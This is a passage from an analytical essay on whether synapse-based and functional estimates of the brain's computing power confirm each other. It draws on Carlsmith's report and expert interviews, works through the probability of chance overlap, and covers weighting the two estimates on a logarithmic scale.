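Counting silent synapses would change most of these results. If every synapse counts for one FLOP per millisecond, the synapse-based range becomes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The highest estimate from Moravec's figure is 100 times too low to reach that range, and the visual cortex estimates reach only its lower part. The estimates from both spike-predicting networks, which hardly overlapped the earlier synapse-based range, cover all of this one.

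If 98% of the operations in the spike-predicting salamander network are multiplications by zero, leaving them out lowers its estimates to between 2 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^17, almost entirely inside the original synapse-based range. But Cerebras's 98% figure describes deep learning in general, and the share may be lower in this network.

### How often wide ranges overlap by chance

Two wide ranges can overlap even if neither has anything to do with the brain. To estimate how often this happens, suppose the true answer could lie anywhere within a span of 15 orders of magnitude, and someone places two ranges in this span at random. One is four orders of magnitude wide, like the synapse-based range, and the other is three, like the range from Moravec's retina figure.

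The bottom of the wider range can be anywhere along 11 orders of magnitude, and the bottom of the narrower one anywhere along 12. Plotting one position against the other gives a rectangle of possible combinations with an area of 11 × 12 = 132. The ranges don't overlap in two triangular corners of this rectangle, one where the wider range is entirely above the narrower one and one where it is entirely below. Each triangle has an area of 8 × 8 ÷ 2 = 32, so the chance of no overlap is 64 ÷ 132, or 48%, and the chance of an overlap is 52%.

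For a total span L and ranges of widths a and b that together fit inside it, the general formula is:

chance of overlap = 1 − (L − a − b)² ÷ ((L − a) × (L − b))

The choice of span matters a lot. According to AI Impacts, published estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. That span of 16 orders of magnitude is close to the one in the example. Including Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^43 for a model of individual molecules would widen it to 31 orders. The table gives the chance that the four-order synapse-based range overlaps with functional ranges of different widths.

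| Width of the functional range | Span of 15 orders | Span of 31 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Moravec's retina figure) | 52% | 24% |
| 4.5 (visual cortex) | 63% | 29% |
| 8 (all the retina estimates, 10^12 to 10^20) | 88% | 42% |

Suppose also that the ranges are certain to overlap if both methods are right. With a functional range three orders of magnitude wide, an overlap is then about twice as likely if the methods are right as it is by chance in the shorter span, and about four times as likely in the longer one. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that both methods were right and a 50% chance that the ranges were random should raise the first figure modestly after seeing an overlap, to between 66% and 81%. If they counted an overlap with any of the retina estimates as a success, a success would be only 1.1 to 2.4 times as likely if the methods were right as it would be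 by chance.

This is an illustration with assumed spans, not a measurement of how reliable the methods are. Nobody chooses estimates at random, and few people would consider 10^40 as plausible as 10^15. Someone who thought only 10 orders of magnitude were plausible would expect the first pair of ranges to overlap 79% of the time. It is also generous to assume that correct methods must overlap, since two sufficient budgets can both be correct and far apart. If the methods share a mistake, their ranges could both be wrong and still overlap more often than random ones.

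Narrower ranges would provide better evidence. Two ranges that are each one order of magnitude wide would overlap only 14% of the time if placed at random in the 15-order span. They would always overlap if both contained the true value, so an overlap would be about seven times as likely in that case as by chance. Neither method is precise enough yet to justify a range that narrow.

### Published comparisons

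Some authors have calculated both kinds of estimate, usually as single numbers. Agreement between single numbers can look more impressive than overlapping ranges, but the inputs are just as uncertain, and errors in them can cancel out.

In a short blog post, *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, Adams (2013) multiplied 10^9 neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike to get 10^15 FLOP/s. He then multiplied Moravec's retina figure by 100,000 to get 10^14, and wrote that this "isn't impossibly far away from the previous estimate".

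The brain has close to 10^11 neurons, about 100 times as many as Adams assumed, but the firing rate he used is 100 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 Hz. Correcting only the neuron count would raise his synapse-based estimate to 10^17, a thousand times his retina estimate. Correcting only the firing rate would lower it to between 10^12 and 10^13, well below the retina estimate. Correcting both gives 10^14 to 10^15, so the two estimates still match, but only because his two large errors were in opposite directions. Adams warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

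Merkle's three estimates from 1989, as Carlsmith reports them, are further apart:

- Merkle counted 10^15 synapses at about 10 impulses a second, which gave 10^16 synaptic operations per second.
- He also started from the energy a spike uses to travel a given distance and the number of synapses along the way, which gave about 2 × 10^15.
- Scaling up from the retina gave 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

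The synapse count and the energy estimate differ by only a factor of five. But both are measured in synaptic operations, so we can use the energy estimate to check how many spikes reach synapses, but not how much computation each spike requires. Only the retina estimate could test the computation per spike, and it is 100 to 10,000 times lower than the synapse count.

Much of this gap may come from the firing rate. Lennie (2003) used the brain's energy consumption to estimate an average firing rate of 0.16 Hz in the cortex, and calculated that 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, Merkle's synapse count would give 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second, and the low end of that range just meets the top of his retina range. With better data, his methods agree more closely than they did in 1989, although this still assumes that one synaptic operation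 is equivalent to one operation in his retina estimate.

Kurzweil's 2005 figures are close together if we compare only the functional ones. He based one on a University of Texas simulation of the cerebellum, which needed 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons. Scaling this up to 10^11 neurons gave 10^15 calculations per second, ten times his figure from sound localisation.

Kurzweil's synapse-based estimate had an upper limit of 10^19 calculations per second, 10,000 to 100,000 times his functional estimates. He assumed 10^14 connections with a reset time of five milliseconds, which gives about 10^16 synaptic transactions per second, and allowed 1,000 calculations per transaction to cover complicated interactions in the dendrites. That reset time implies that each synapse works 200 times a second, which is closer to a maximum than an average. At Carlsmith's rates, the same calculation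 gives 10^16 to 10^17, still at least ten times the cerebellum estimate. Kurzweil's two functional figures may support each other, but they don't confirm that a spike needs 1,000 calculations.

Readers can also easily mistake Carlsmith's results for closer agreement than he claimed. He considered two methods besides the mechanistic and functional ones. The limit method calculates a ceiling from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information and the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. That ceiling is about 10^21 FLOP/s for 8-bit operations. The communication method uses how much information the brain can move around, as AI Impacts did with TEPS. Carlsmith said he had not vetted the communication method's estimates.

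He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks required more than 10^21. These are two separate judgements, not the ends of a range on which four methods converge. The ceiling of 10^21 can't confirm an estimate below it, because it is equally compatible with a true requirement of 10^13 or 10^20.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put the brain's own performance at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the top of the synapse-based range. A few of Carlsmith's calculations reach this level. Scaling up the primate retina network by synapse count gives 10^20 FLOP/s. He also calculated about 10^21 for a model that represents each neuron with a deep network, like the one Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained to imitate a detailed simulation of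 a single neuron. But he considered the retina networks only weak evidence for higher requirements, and thought that even a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, at 10^17 FLOP/s, was probably more than enough to capture what determines when neurons fire.

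## Checking how independent the two methods are

If both estimates use the same number, an error in that number changes both by the same factor, so a match between them can't reveal the error. We can write out both calculations to find any numbers they share.

### The synapse count cancels

Let S be the number of synapses in the brain, r the average firing rate and c the number of FLOP for each spike through a synapse. The synapse-based estimate, B, is:

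B = S × r × c

For the functional estimate, F, let C be the machine's cost in FLOP/s and s the number of synapses in the region whose work it does. A researcher who scales up by synapse count multiplies C by S ÷ s:

F = C × S ÷ s

Dividing the second estimate by the first gives:

F ÷ B = (C ÷ s) ÷ (r × c)

The synapse count, S, cancels out of the ratio between the two estimates. Someone who assumes the brain has 10^13 synapses and someone who assumes 10^17 will get totals that differ by a factor of 10,000, but they will get the same ratio. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not evidence that the synapse count is right.

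This leaves two estimates of computing power per synapse to compare. C ÷ s is the machine's computing power for each synapse in the region, and r × c is the synapse-based estimate. With Carlsmith's values of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, r × c is 0.1 to 100 FLOP/s per synapse. This range spans three orders of magnitude, one fewer than the range for the whole brain, because it doesn't include the tenfold uncertainty about S.

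Only the product of r and c appears in the formula, so agreement between the two estimates can't determine r and c individually. An allowance of 1 FLOP/s per synapse could mean one spike per second at 1 FLOP each, or one spike every ten seconds at 10 FLOP each.

Scaling by neuron count leads to a similar result. Let N be the number of neurons in the brain, n the number in the region and k the brain's average number of synapses per neuron, so that S = N × k. Then:

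F ÷ B = (C ÷ n) ÷ (k × r × c)

This time N cancels. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, the synapse-based estimate is 100 to 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron. A match now also depends on k, but only through its product with two other uncertain numbers.

Scaling by mass or volume avoids the cancellation, because S then appears in only one of the two estimates. But it requires assuming that a gram of the region does as much computation as an average gram of brain.

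Because of this cancellation, a functional estimate scaled by synapses can't settle which synapse count is right. This matters because, according to Carlsmith, most of the variation among synapse-based estimates comes from the choice of synapse count and firing rate, and little from differences in how they are calculated.

### Cost per synapse in three cases

The table applies the formula to three kinds of machine. For V1, it assumes 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^9 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

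| Machine and region | Machine cost (FLOP/s) | Synapses in the region | FLOP/s per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's robot vision, retina | 10^9 | 10^9 | 1 |
| Salamander spike network, retina | 10^13 | 10^9 | 10^4 |
| Primate spike network, retina | 10^14 | 10^9 | 10^5 |
| EfficientNet-B2, V1, before corrections | 10^10 | 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^13 | 0.0003 to 0.03 |
| Synapse-based allowance | | | 0.1 to 100 |

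Moravec's figure falls within the allowed range. If it is right and retinal synapses are typical of the brain, each spike through a synapse needs 1 to 10 FLOP at the firing rates above.

That conclusion depends on the retina having a billion synapses, a figure from Sarpeshkar that Carlsmith couldn't trace to its source. The retina has about 10^7 to 10^8 neurons, so a billion synapses would mean only 10 to 100 per neuron. The retina seems to have sparser connections than the cortex, but the exact number is unreliable. If the true count were 10^11, Moravec's estimate of computation per synapse would fall to 0.01, a tenth of the bottom of the range. The salamander network's would fall to 100, at the top of the range.

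The spike-predicting networks currently use 100 to 1,000 times more FLOP per synapse than the highest allowance. The synapse-based estimate would match them only if each spike through a synapse needed 10^4 to 10^6 FLOP. Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that even thousands of FLOP would be very strange, since a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms and each is noisy. His best guess was 10 to 100 FLOP.

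Part of the gap could instead come from the firing rate. The synapse-based allowance uses the brain's average firing rate, but some neurons in early sensory systems release chemical signals continuously rather than only when they spike. If retinal synapses were 100 times as active as average ones, the salamander network's estimate for an average synapse would be 100 FLOP/s, just within the range. The same adjustment would lower Moravec's figure to 0.01 FLOP/s, below the range.

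Without corrections for task share and performance, EfficientNet-B2 uses too few FLOP/s per synapse to match the synapse-based range. Multiplying by 1,000, for a task share of 1% and a performance correction of 10, gives 0.3 to 30 FLOP/s per synapse, which is entirely inside that range. Carlsmith's highest combined correction, 100,000, gives 30 to 3,000, much of which is above it. The combined correction has to be between about 300 and 3,000 for the whole V1 range to fall inside the synapse-based one. This window is narrower than the one for whole-brain totals because uncertainty about the number of synapses per neuron now widens EfficientNet-B2's range instead of the synapse-based one.

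### Errors that affect both methods

Even when S cancels, the two estimates of FLOP/s per synapse might not be independent, and in one case they come from almost the same calculation. Carlsmith mentions an estimate by Sarpeshkar that the retina performs at least 10^10 FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar got this figure by assuming at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second. If someone scaled it up to the whole brain by synapse count, the result would look like a functional estimate, but it would assume 12 FLOP/s per synapse whatever the retina does. It would therefore match the synapse-based range because it was calculated in the same way.

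A less obvious example comes from Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford University who worked on the salamander network, suggested that a model of the whole retina might need about one simple unit per cell. Each unit would apply a linear filter (a kind of weighted sum) and then a threshold. If each unit multiplies and adds once per synapse every 10 milliseconds, a billion synapses would take 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or 200 per synapse. This is only twice the highest allowance, and 50 times less than the salamander network needs. But the figure follows from the update rate and the assumption that a weighted sum is enough, and a low number of FLOP per spike rests on that same assumption about weighted sums.

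That assumption could be badly wrong. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, calculated that the brain performs about 10^15 multiplications per second if neurons only weight their inputs and add them up. But he thought real neurons are very non-linear, so their response is far from a simple sum, and each might be equivalent to a three-layer neural network that trains itself internally. That would raise the total by a factor of about 100,000, to 10^20 per second, or 10^6 per second for each synapse, using his count of 10^14 synapses.

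A machine that did the whole job of V1 could expose an error of this size, unless it used a much more efficient method than the brain. EfficientNet-B2 does only part of the job. To match Kording's high figure, the corrections would have to multiply its compute by at least 30 million, which is 300 times the multiplier in Carlsmith's highest case. Some people will find that absurd and conclude that 10^20 is too high. But someone who thinks neurons do complicated things inside the cell may also think that V1 does far more than label pictures. Carlsmith's impression was that experts lean towards either simplicity or complexity in general, so the same leaning could affect both the number of FLOP per spike and the task share.

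Measurements of brain activity don't solve this problem. Simple models explain about 30% of the variation in V1's activity, but Kording pointed out that you could explain half the variation in the activity of a computer's transistors just by knowing that it is off at night. He thought some V1 neurons might stay silent until a certain feature appears and then perform a complicated analysis. Researchers who saw these neurons respond to edges would wrongly conclude that they only detect edges.

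Marblestone raised the wider concern that some theories in neuroscience may survive because they explain some of the data and are simple enough for people to think of, and because researchers lack the tools to see anything more complicated. He considered a fundamental mistake about neurons very unlikely, but such a mistake would probably affect both methods.

The two methods also share some of their evidence. Deep networks have succeeded at predicting the retina's spikes, which Marblestone found fairly persuasive evidence that simplified models of the retina can work. Meister held a similar view, according to Open Philanthropy's notes. He saw no evidence that forces us to assume complex chemical computation, and thought that multiplying the number of synapses by the rate of arriving spikes was roughly the right approach. He was also sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. These are reasonable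 views, but anyone who uses the retina both to justify a low number of FLOP per spike and to make a functional estimate is counting some of the same evidence twice.

Networks fitted to neural activity could make both methods' figures too high. In the salamander network, about 95% of the computation is in the first layer, where each unit reads a patch of 15 by 15 pixels at 40 successive moments. Halving the number of moments would nearly halve the total computation, though the predictions might get worse. Baccus thought a fairly small network would probably be enough to replicate the retina, and that adding some of the retina's non-linear mechanisms to his own models could make them simpler.

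The network of Beniaguev and colleagues, which leads to a mechanistic estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, may also be larger than it needs to be. This estimate and the highest one from the primate retina network, 10^20 FLOP/s, are weak independent support for a very high requirement, because both use deep networks to imitate the output of neurons and neither shows how small such a network could be. Carlsmith left open the possibility that these networks reveal real complexity that simpler models miss.

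Finally, people who make these estimates usually know what answer others expect. Carlsmith's mechanistic range has separate parts for signals at synapses, determining when neurons fire, and learning, each with an upper end of 10^17 FLOP/s. He said he started from 1 FLOP per spike and then noted what another factor of 10 to 100 would cover. He called his low and high choices "neither principled nor fully independent". He was describing the parts of the mechanistic range, so this doesn't show that he fitted the functional estimates to it.

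However, Carlsmith chose the corrections for the visual cortex in the same investigation, and could see which values would produce a match. He said he had pulled the largest performance correction, 1,000, out of thin air. Amodei had suggested arguments for both methods, including using V1 as a cautious basis for comparison. Carlsmith also warned that the way he found experts to interview probably favoured those sympathetic to lower requirements. For a cleaner test, one group could choose the task share and performance correction without knowing the synapse-based range, and another group could then compare the results.

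### What a working machine adds

The amount of computation the machine uses is the most independent part of the comparison. Engineers can measure EfficientNet-B2's accuracy and FLOP count without knowing anything about synapses, and both measurements would still hold if neuroscientists were wrong about how neurons work.

A synapse-based estimate doesn't test performance in this way. A researcher can multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate and the FLOP per spike without showing that a model with that much computing power would see, speak or plan. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which researchers had mapped by 1986. Updating every connection 1,000 times a second, at 1 FLOP each, would take about 7 million FLOP/s, far less than an ordinary computer can do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm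 that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

This failure means that even an exact synapse count is not evidence that a model of that size will work, but it doesn't show that the worm needs more computation. Marblestone thought other explanations were likely, especially the difficulty of finding the right settings for the model, and he saw no reason why an animal that mostly swims around and follows food would need much computing power.

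The machines in functional estimates introduce a different weakness, because researchers can use only tasks that machines already do. If these are the tasks that need the least computation, estimates based on them will be too low for the brain as a whole. Kording said in 2019 that vision might be comparatively easy, and gave high-level decision-making as an example of something that nobody knew how to automate. A task that seems hard may turn out to need little computation. Kording noted that people saw chess and multiplying large numbers as strong signs of intelligence until machines did both fairly easily.

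Marblestone considered a similar worry about the retina, that scientists might understand it only because it is unusually simple. He didn't think this cancelled out the evidence. He thought researchers had made more progress on the retina largely because it is easier to experiment on, not because they tried many parts of the brain and succeeded only with the simple ones.

### Do brain regions have separate jobs?

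To scale up from a region, a researcher has to know how much of the brain does the task, and there may be no clear answer. Kording told Open Philanthropy that the traditional view that each area has its own simple job "is dying". When researchers look for a signal that matters to an animal, they find it everywhere. V1, for example, contains signals about expectations as well as movement. In the primary motor cortex, rewards explain more of the variation in activity than movement does. Kording accepted that there is some specialisation, since sound explains more of the activity in the auditory cortex than in the visual cortex.

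V1 also receives a lot of information from other parts of the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Won Mok Shim, August 7, 2019* (2019), Shim, a neuroscientist at Sungkyunkwan University, described illusions in which two objects cover the same area of the retina but look different in size. Activity in V1 reflects the size the person perceives. One possible explanation is that higher areas send predictions to V1, which compares them with the signals from the eye and sends back the difference. Shim thought researchers might be able to estimate how much of V1's anatomy fits the older, one-way account, but that doing the same for its function would be quite difficult.

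Meister also doubted that parts of the brain have separate jobs, but treated the retina as an exception. The retina provides all of the brain's visual input, and information flows through it almost entirely in one direction. This doubt therefore applies less to Moravec's figure for the retina than to estimates from V1.

We don't know s, the number of synapses in the formula that do the task. The FLOP/s per synapse would be higher than the table shows if V1 also does other work, because fewer synapses would be doing image recognition, and lower if recognition also depends on other areas. Kording estimated that roughly half of the brain's hardware processes vision. Dividing EfficientNet-B2's FLOP/s by half the number of synapses in the brain gives 0.00002 to 0.0002 FLOP/s per synapse, at least 500 times below the lowest allowance.

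Kording used this share in a low estimate. He reasoned that if half of the brain is for vision, and machines can do much of that work with modest computing power, the other half may not be especially difficult either. His highest estimate is 10^20, and he put his lowest something like ten orders of magnitude below that, so the vision-based estimate would be around 10^10. That is about 100,000 times below his figure for neurons that only compute weighted sums, so the two methods don't agree in his case.

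Defenders of the functional method can reply that it only requires a machine to perform the task. A machine that recognises objects as well as a person doesn't need to reproduce the movement signals in V1 or make the same mistakes. Kording agreed that it may be much easier to reproduce the inputs and outputs of a task than the activity inside the brain, and gave chess as an example.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the machine must imitate every signal in V1, but it doesn't determine what share of the brain to divide by. Carlsmith suggested, as a loose guide, the share of spikes or energy use that comes from performing the task, wherever in the brain it occurs, so regions don't need to have separate jobs. However, the brain can use a lot of energy on a task that takes a computer almost no work.

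Carlsmith's example is multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which are up to about ten digits long. Suppose a person takes 100 seconds to do this mentally, using 1% of the brain. A computer needs 1 FLOP, so matching the person's pace takes 0.01 FLOP/s. Dividing by 1% gives an absurdly low 1 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith answered that evolution did not shape the brain to multiply large numbers, and that spotting food and predators is a better test of what it can do. This seems right, but it means a functional estimate also depends on a judgement about which tasks the brain does efficiently.

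The share matters less as machines become able to do more of what the brain does. If one machine could do everything a person can, its computing power would be enough to match a person's abilities without any scaling, however much the brain's regions depend on each other.

### Why agreement sets no minimum

If the synapse-based and functional estimates are each enough FLOP/s to perform the brain's tasks, we know only that the minimum needed is no larger than the lower estimate. If both estimates were 10^15 FLOP/s, the minimum could still be 10^14 or 10^10. If one were 10^15 and the other 10^13, we would know more about the minimum than if both were 10^15, because it could be at most 10^13.

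Two estimates of computing power can agree and both be far too high. Programmers once simulated the MOS 6502 processor transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about 1 million clock cycles a second, while the simulation managed about 1,000 on a computer that ran at about a billion. The computer needed roughly a million cycles to simulate one cycle of the chip. Two teams that based their estimates on simulations like this might agree closely, but their agreement wouldn't show that a program needs that much computing power to do what the chip does.

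Both methods may overestimate the computation needed. Meister told Open Philanthropy that very large groups of neurons often represent the same quantity, probably because a single neuron would be too unreliable. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), cited by Carlsmith, suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Marblestone thought that many neurons and synapses might exist mainly to help the brain learn, in which case a program could reproduce the learned skill with much less computation.

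Artificial networks can be wasteful too. Ravi (2018), also cited by Carlsmith, describes a method that made an image classifier 22 times smaller but reduced its accuracy by 4.6 to 7%. The forum post *Estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition* warns that this kind of comparison gives no sharp limits and can't show whether other algorithms would need much less computation.

To establish the minimum computation a task needs, someone would have to show that no method uses less. The small amount of information that people produce doesn't establish a minimum either, because a task can have a short answer and still take a lot of computation. Finding the prime factors of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took the equivalent of roughly 900 years on a single processor core. Meister said that typing, speaking and playing the piano convey only about 10 to 40 bits per second, and he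 took this as a sign that people overestimate how sophisticated human tasks are. He knew that some tasks with short answers take a lot of computation, but he saw no evidence that human tasks are like this.

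## Deciding how much weight to give each method

Anyone who needs a single figure for the brain's computing power has to decide how much to trust each method. The standard statistical formula for averaging two uncertain estimates of the same quantity gives more weight to the more precise one and accounts for any errors they share.

### Averaging on a logarithmic scale

When estimates differ by several factors of ten, averaging their exponents makes more sense than averaging the numbers themselves. The ordinary average of 10^13 and 10^17 is about 5 × 10^16, which depends almost entirely on the larger number. Averaging the exponents gives 15, so the combined estimate is 10^15.

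On this scale, the standard deviation of each estimate is in orders of magnitude. If errors follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1 means the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of the estimate.

Let b be the exponent of the synapse-based estimate and σ₁ its standard deviation, and let f and σ₂ be the same for the functional estimate. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the synapse-based estimate gets a weight of w, the combined exponent is w × b + (1 − w) × f. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is:

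w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

The best weight is the one that makes this variance as small as possible:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With that weight, the variance becomes:

combined variance = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Nobody has measured how accurate either method is, so this example assumes a standard deviation of 1 for the synapse-based estimate and 1.5 for the functional one. If their errors are uncorrelated, the weight on the synapse-based estimate, w, is 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or 69%.

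| Correlation (ρ) | Weight of synapse-based estimate | Weight of functional estimate | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 0.98 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

In this example, the functional estimate adds nothing when the two estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.67. Suppose that each estimate's error is the sum of a part they share and a part of its own. At 0.67, the shared part makes up all of the synapse-based estimate's error. The functional estimate contains the same error plus more of its own, so it can't be used to correct the synapse-based estimate. At 0.5, the shared part accounts for three-quarters of the variance of the synapse-based estimate, and the functional estimate helps only a little.

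The result also depends on which functional estimate goes into the average. The midpoint of the synapse-based range is 10^15. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the functional estimates is 10^13.5 using Moravec's retina figure and 10^18.5 using the primate retina network. With no correlation, averaging the synapse-based midpoint with Moravec's gives about 3.5 × 10^14, and averaging it with the primate network's gives about 1.2 × 10^16. These results differ by a factor of about 35, even though the functional estimate gets less than a third of the weight.

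The combined standard deviation doesn't depend on whether the two estimates agree, so the actual gap between them is a useful check on the assumed inputs. With uncorrelated errors, the standard deviation of the gap should be √3.25, or about 1.8 orders of magnitude. Moravec's midpoint is 1.5 orders below 10^15, which is unremarkable. The primate network's midpoint is 3.5 orders above it, almost twice the expected standard deviation, so at least one of the estimates is probably less accurate than the example assumes.

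The formula also makes sense only if both methods give uncertain estimates of the same number, such as the computing power needed to run a particular kind of brain model. If both amounts were known to be enough, there would be no reason to average them, because the smaller one would do.

### Where the standard deviations could come from

One way to choose the inputs is to start from the ranges Carlsmith gives for each number in his calculations. If the errors in these numbers are independent, their variances add on a logarithmic scale.

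For the synapse-based estimate, his ranges span one order of magnitude for the number of synapses, one for the firing rate and two for the FLOP per spike. If each range extends one standard deviation either side of its midpoint, the three standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The variances add up to 1.5, so the standard deviation of the whole estimate is about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

For the visual cortex, the share of the brain's capacity used to classify images ranges from 0.003% to 1%, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The performance correction ranges from 10 to 1,000, or two orders of magnitude. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 orders of magnitude. With no correlation, the synapse-based estimate gets 63% of the weight, slightly less than in the first example.

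But Carlsmith's ranges are guesses, and they don't account for his doubt about whether the task share has a true value. Someone who shares that doubt might double the functional estimate's standard deviation to about 3, which would reduce its weight from 37% to roughly 13%.

### Carlsmith's judgement

Carlsmith didn't use a formula, and describes his conclusions as a subjective synthesis of the evidence. He puts the most weight on the mechanistic method and gives three reasons for trusting functional estimates less:

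- It is unclear how many FLOP/s a machine would need to fully replicate what the brain region does.
- In the case of the visual cortex, it is unclear what the region does.
- In the case of the retina, the region differs from the rest of the brain.

All three are reasons to think the functional estimates have large errors, which would mean a larger σ₂ in the formula. A correlation between the methods' errors would be a further reason to give the functional estimates less weight.

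He finds the mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, partly because of the direct arguments for it and partly because various experts were sympathetic to it, though others were more sceptical. He thinks the arguments that less would be enough are stronger than the arguments that the brain's tasks require more. But he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is necessary.

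Carlsmith uses the functional estimates to check whether the mechanistic range is much too low, rather than averaging the two. To get a whole-brain figure well above 10^17 FLOP/s from the image classifier EfficientNet-B2, someone would have to believe that, at ten images a second, it uses only about 0.1% of the FLOP/s needed to do the work of 1% of V1. He thinks 1% of V1 is a fairly cautious choice, since classifiers are among the best predictors of V1's activity. He therefore takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

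Evidence this weak should change someone's view only slightly. For example, someone might initially think there is a 30% chance that the range is much too low, and that a classifier that uses as little compute as EfficientNet-B2 is 1.5 times as likely to exist if the range isn't much too low as if it is. Learning that the classifier exists should then lower their 30% to about 22%.

Carlsmith considered the retina networks, which suggest requirements above 10^17, even weaker evidence. He was wary of relying on a few studies he hadn't examined in depth, and he didn't know what the networks would look like at the scale of a whole retina. He still thought they were worth understanding better, because the large network that imitates a single cortical neuron also suggests high requirements.

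Joe Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer with the right software to match the brain's performance. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%.

The second judgement relies mostly on arguments about energy. For example, the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, each second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. If he is right, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough. This argument doesn't depend on how many synapses there are or what V1 does, so it could still hold if the assumptions behind both other methods were wrong.

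In an appendix, Carlsmith gives more detailed probabilities for a narrower question. The question is how many FLOP/s would be enough to run a model that can perform the brain's tasks and has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. He gives about a 15% chance to less than 10^13 FLOP/s and about 30% to between 10^13 and 10^15, which leaves about 55% for more than 10^15. His best guess for the median is around 10^15.

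These probabilities are consistent with his view that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks. Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that a program can perform those tasks without representing every neuron, so the chance that 10^15 is enough for them can be higher than the 45% chance that it is enough for this kind of model.

The figures in the appendix also suggest that a standard deviation of 1 is too small. If Carlsmith's probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 15% chance of less than 10^13 and a 45% chance of less than 10^15 imply a standard deviation of about 2.2. Using 2.2 for the synapse-based estimate and 3.3 for the functional one would leave the weights in the first example unchanged, because they depend only on the correlation and the ratio of the standard deviations. But with no correlation, the combined standard deviation would rise from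 0.83 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith warned that his probabilities kept changing even in the final stages of the project.

### The case for preferring functional estimates

Moravec and Drexler both based their estimates on what machines can do, so the estimates measure useful work. If a machine without synapses can do the same job, we don't have to decide whether the chemistry inside a synapse matters.

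Anyone making a synapse-based estimate has to decide what to count, and each choice leads to a different total. The brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes through synapses, and Carlsmith notes that the philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins instead of neurons. Carlsmith writes that researchers have to explain why they count one kind of event and not another, and why a program that reproduces those events could perform the brain's tasks.

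The functional method's advantage is clearer when we apply both methods to a computer whose speed we know. Christiano suggested that a good definition of the brain's computing capacity should, when applied to a computer, give the number of FLOP/s the computer actually performs. Counting transistors on the V100 chip gives an estimate that is off by a factor of 200,000. For the functional estimate, suppose the chip spends a tenth of its capacity classifying 1,000 images a second, and a separate program needs 10^10 FLOP to classify each image. The estimate is then 1,000 × 10^10 ÷ 0.1, or 10^14 FLOP/s, which matches the chip's actual speed.

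However, this works only because we know the task share and because the two programs are equally efficient. If the separate program needed only a hundredth as much computation per image, the estimate would be 10^12. That would understate the chip's computing power, but it might still show how much computing power someone needs to do the chip's work.

Synapse-based estimates also depend on biological measurements that may turn out to be wrong. Carlsmith was surprised at how uncertain many basic facts about the brain are. Scientists widely accepted that the brain has ten glia (non-neuronal cells that help support neurons) for every neuron, until better counts showed a ratio of about one to one. He also thought the average firing rate might be closer to 10 Hz than to the 0.1–1 Hz range, which would raise a synapse-based estimate by a factor of 10 to 100. A functional estimate that scales up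 by mass wouldn't change, because it doesn't use the firing rate.

Which method deserves more weight depends partly on the question. For simulating a brain neuron by neuron, the mechanistic method should get most of the weight, because a machine that performs the same tasks in another way is little evidence of how much computing power the simulation needs. The mechanistic method is also more reasonable for abilities that no machine has matched, because the functional method has no machine to compare them with.

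Functional estimates deserve more weight when the goal is to predict what engineers will build. Carlsmith considers the quantity most directly relevant to AI timelines to be the computing power of the first human-built systems that can perform the brain's tasks. He writes that functional estimates are "especially relevant" to this quantity, and mechanistic ones less so, because functional estimates are based on machines people have already built. His preference for the mechanistic method comes from a broader investigation of how much computing power would be enough in principle, so the same weights don't automatically suit forecasting.

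But even for forecasting, the comparison is useful only if the machines do enough of what the brain does. We can't infer how much computation engineers will need for scientific reasoning from how much they needed to classify images, even if we scale that amount up by neuron count.

### Evidence that would change the weights

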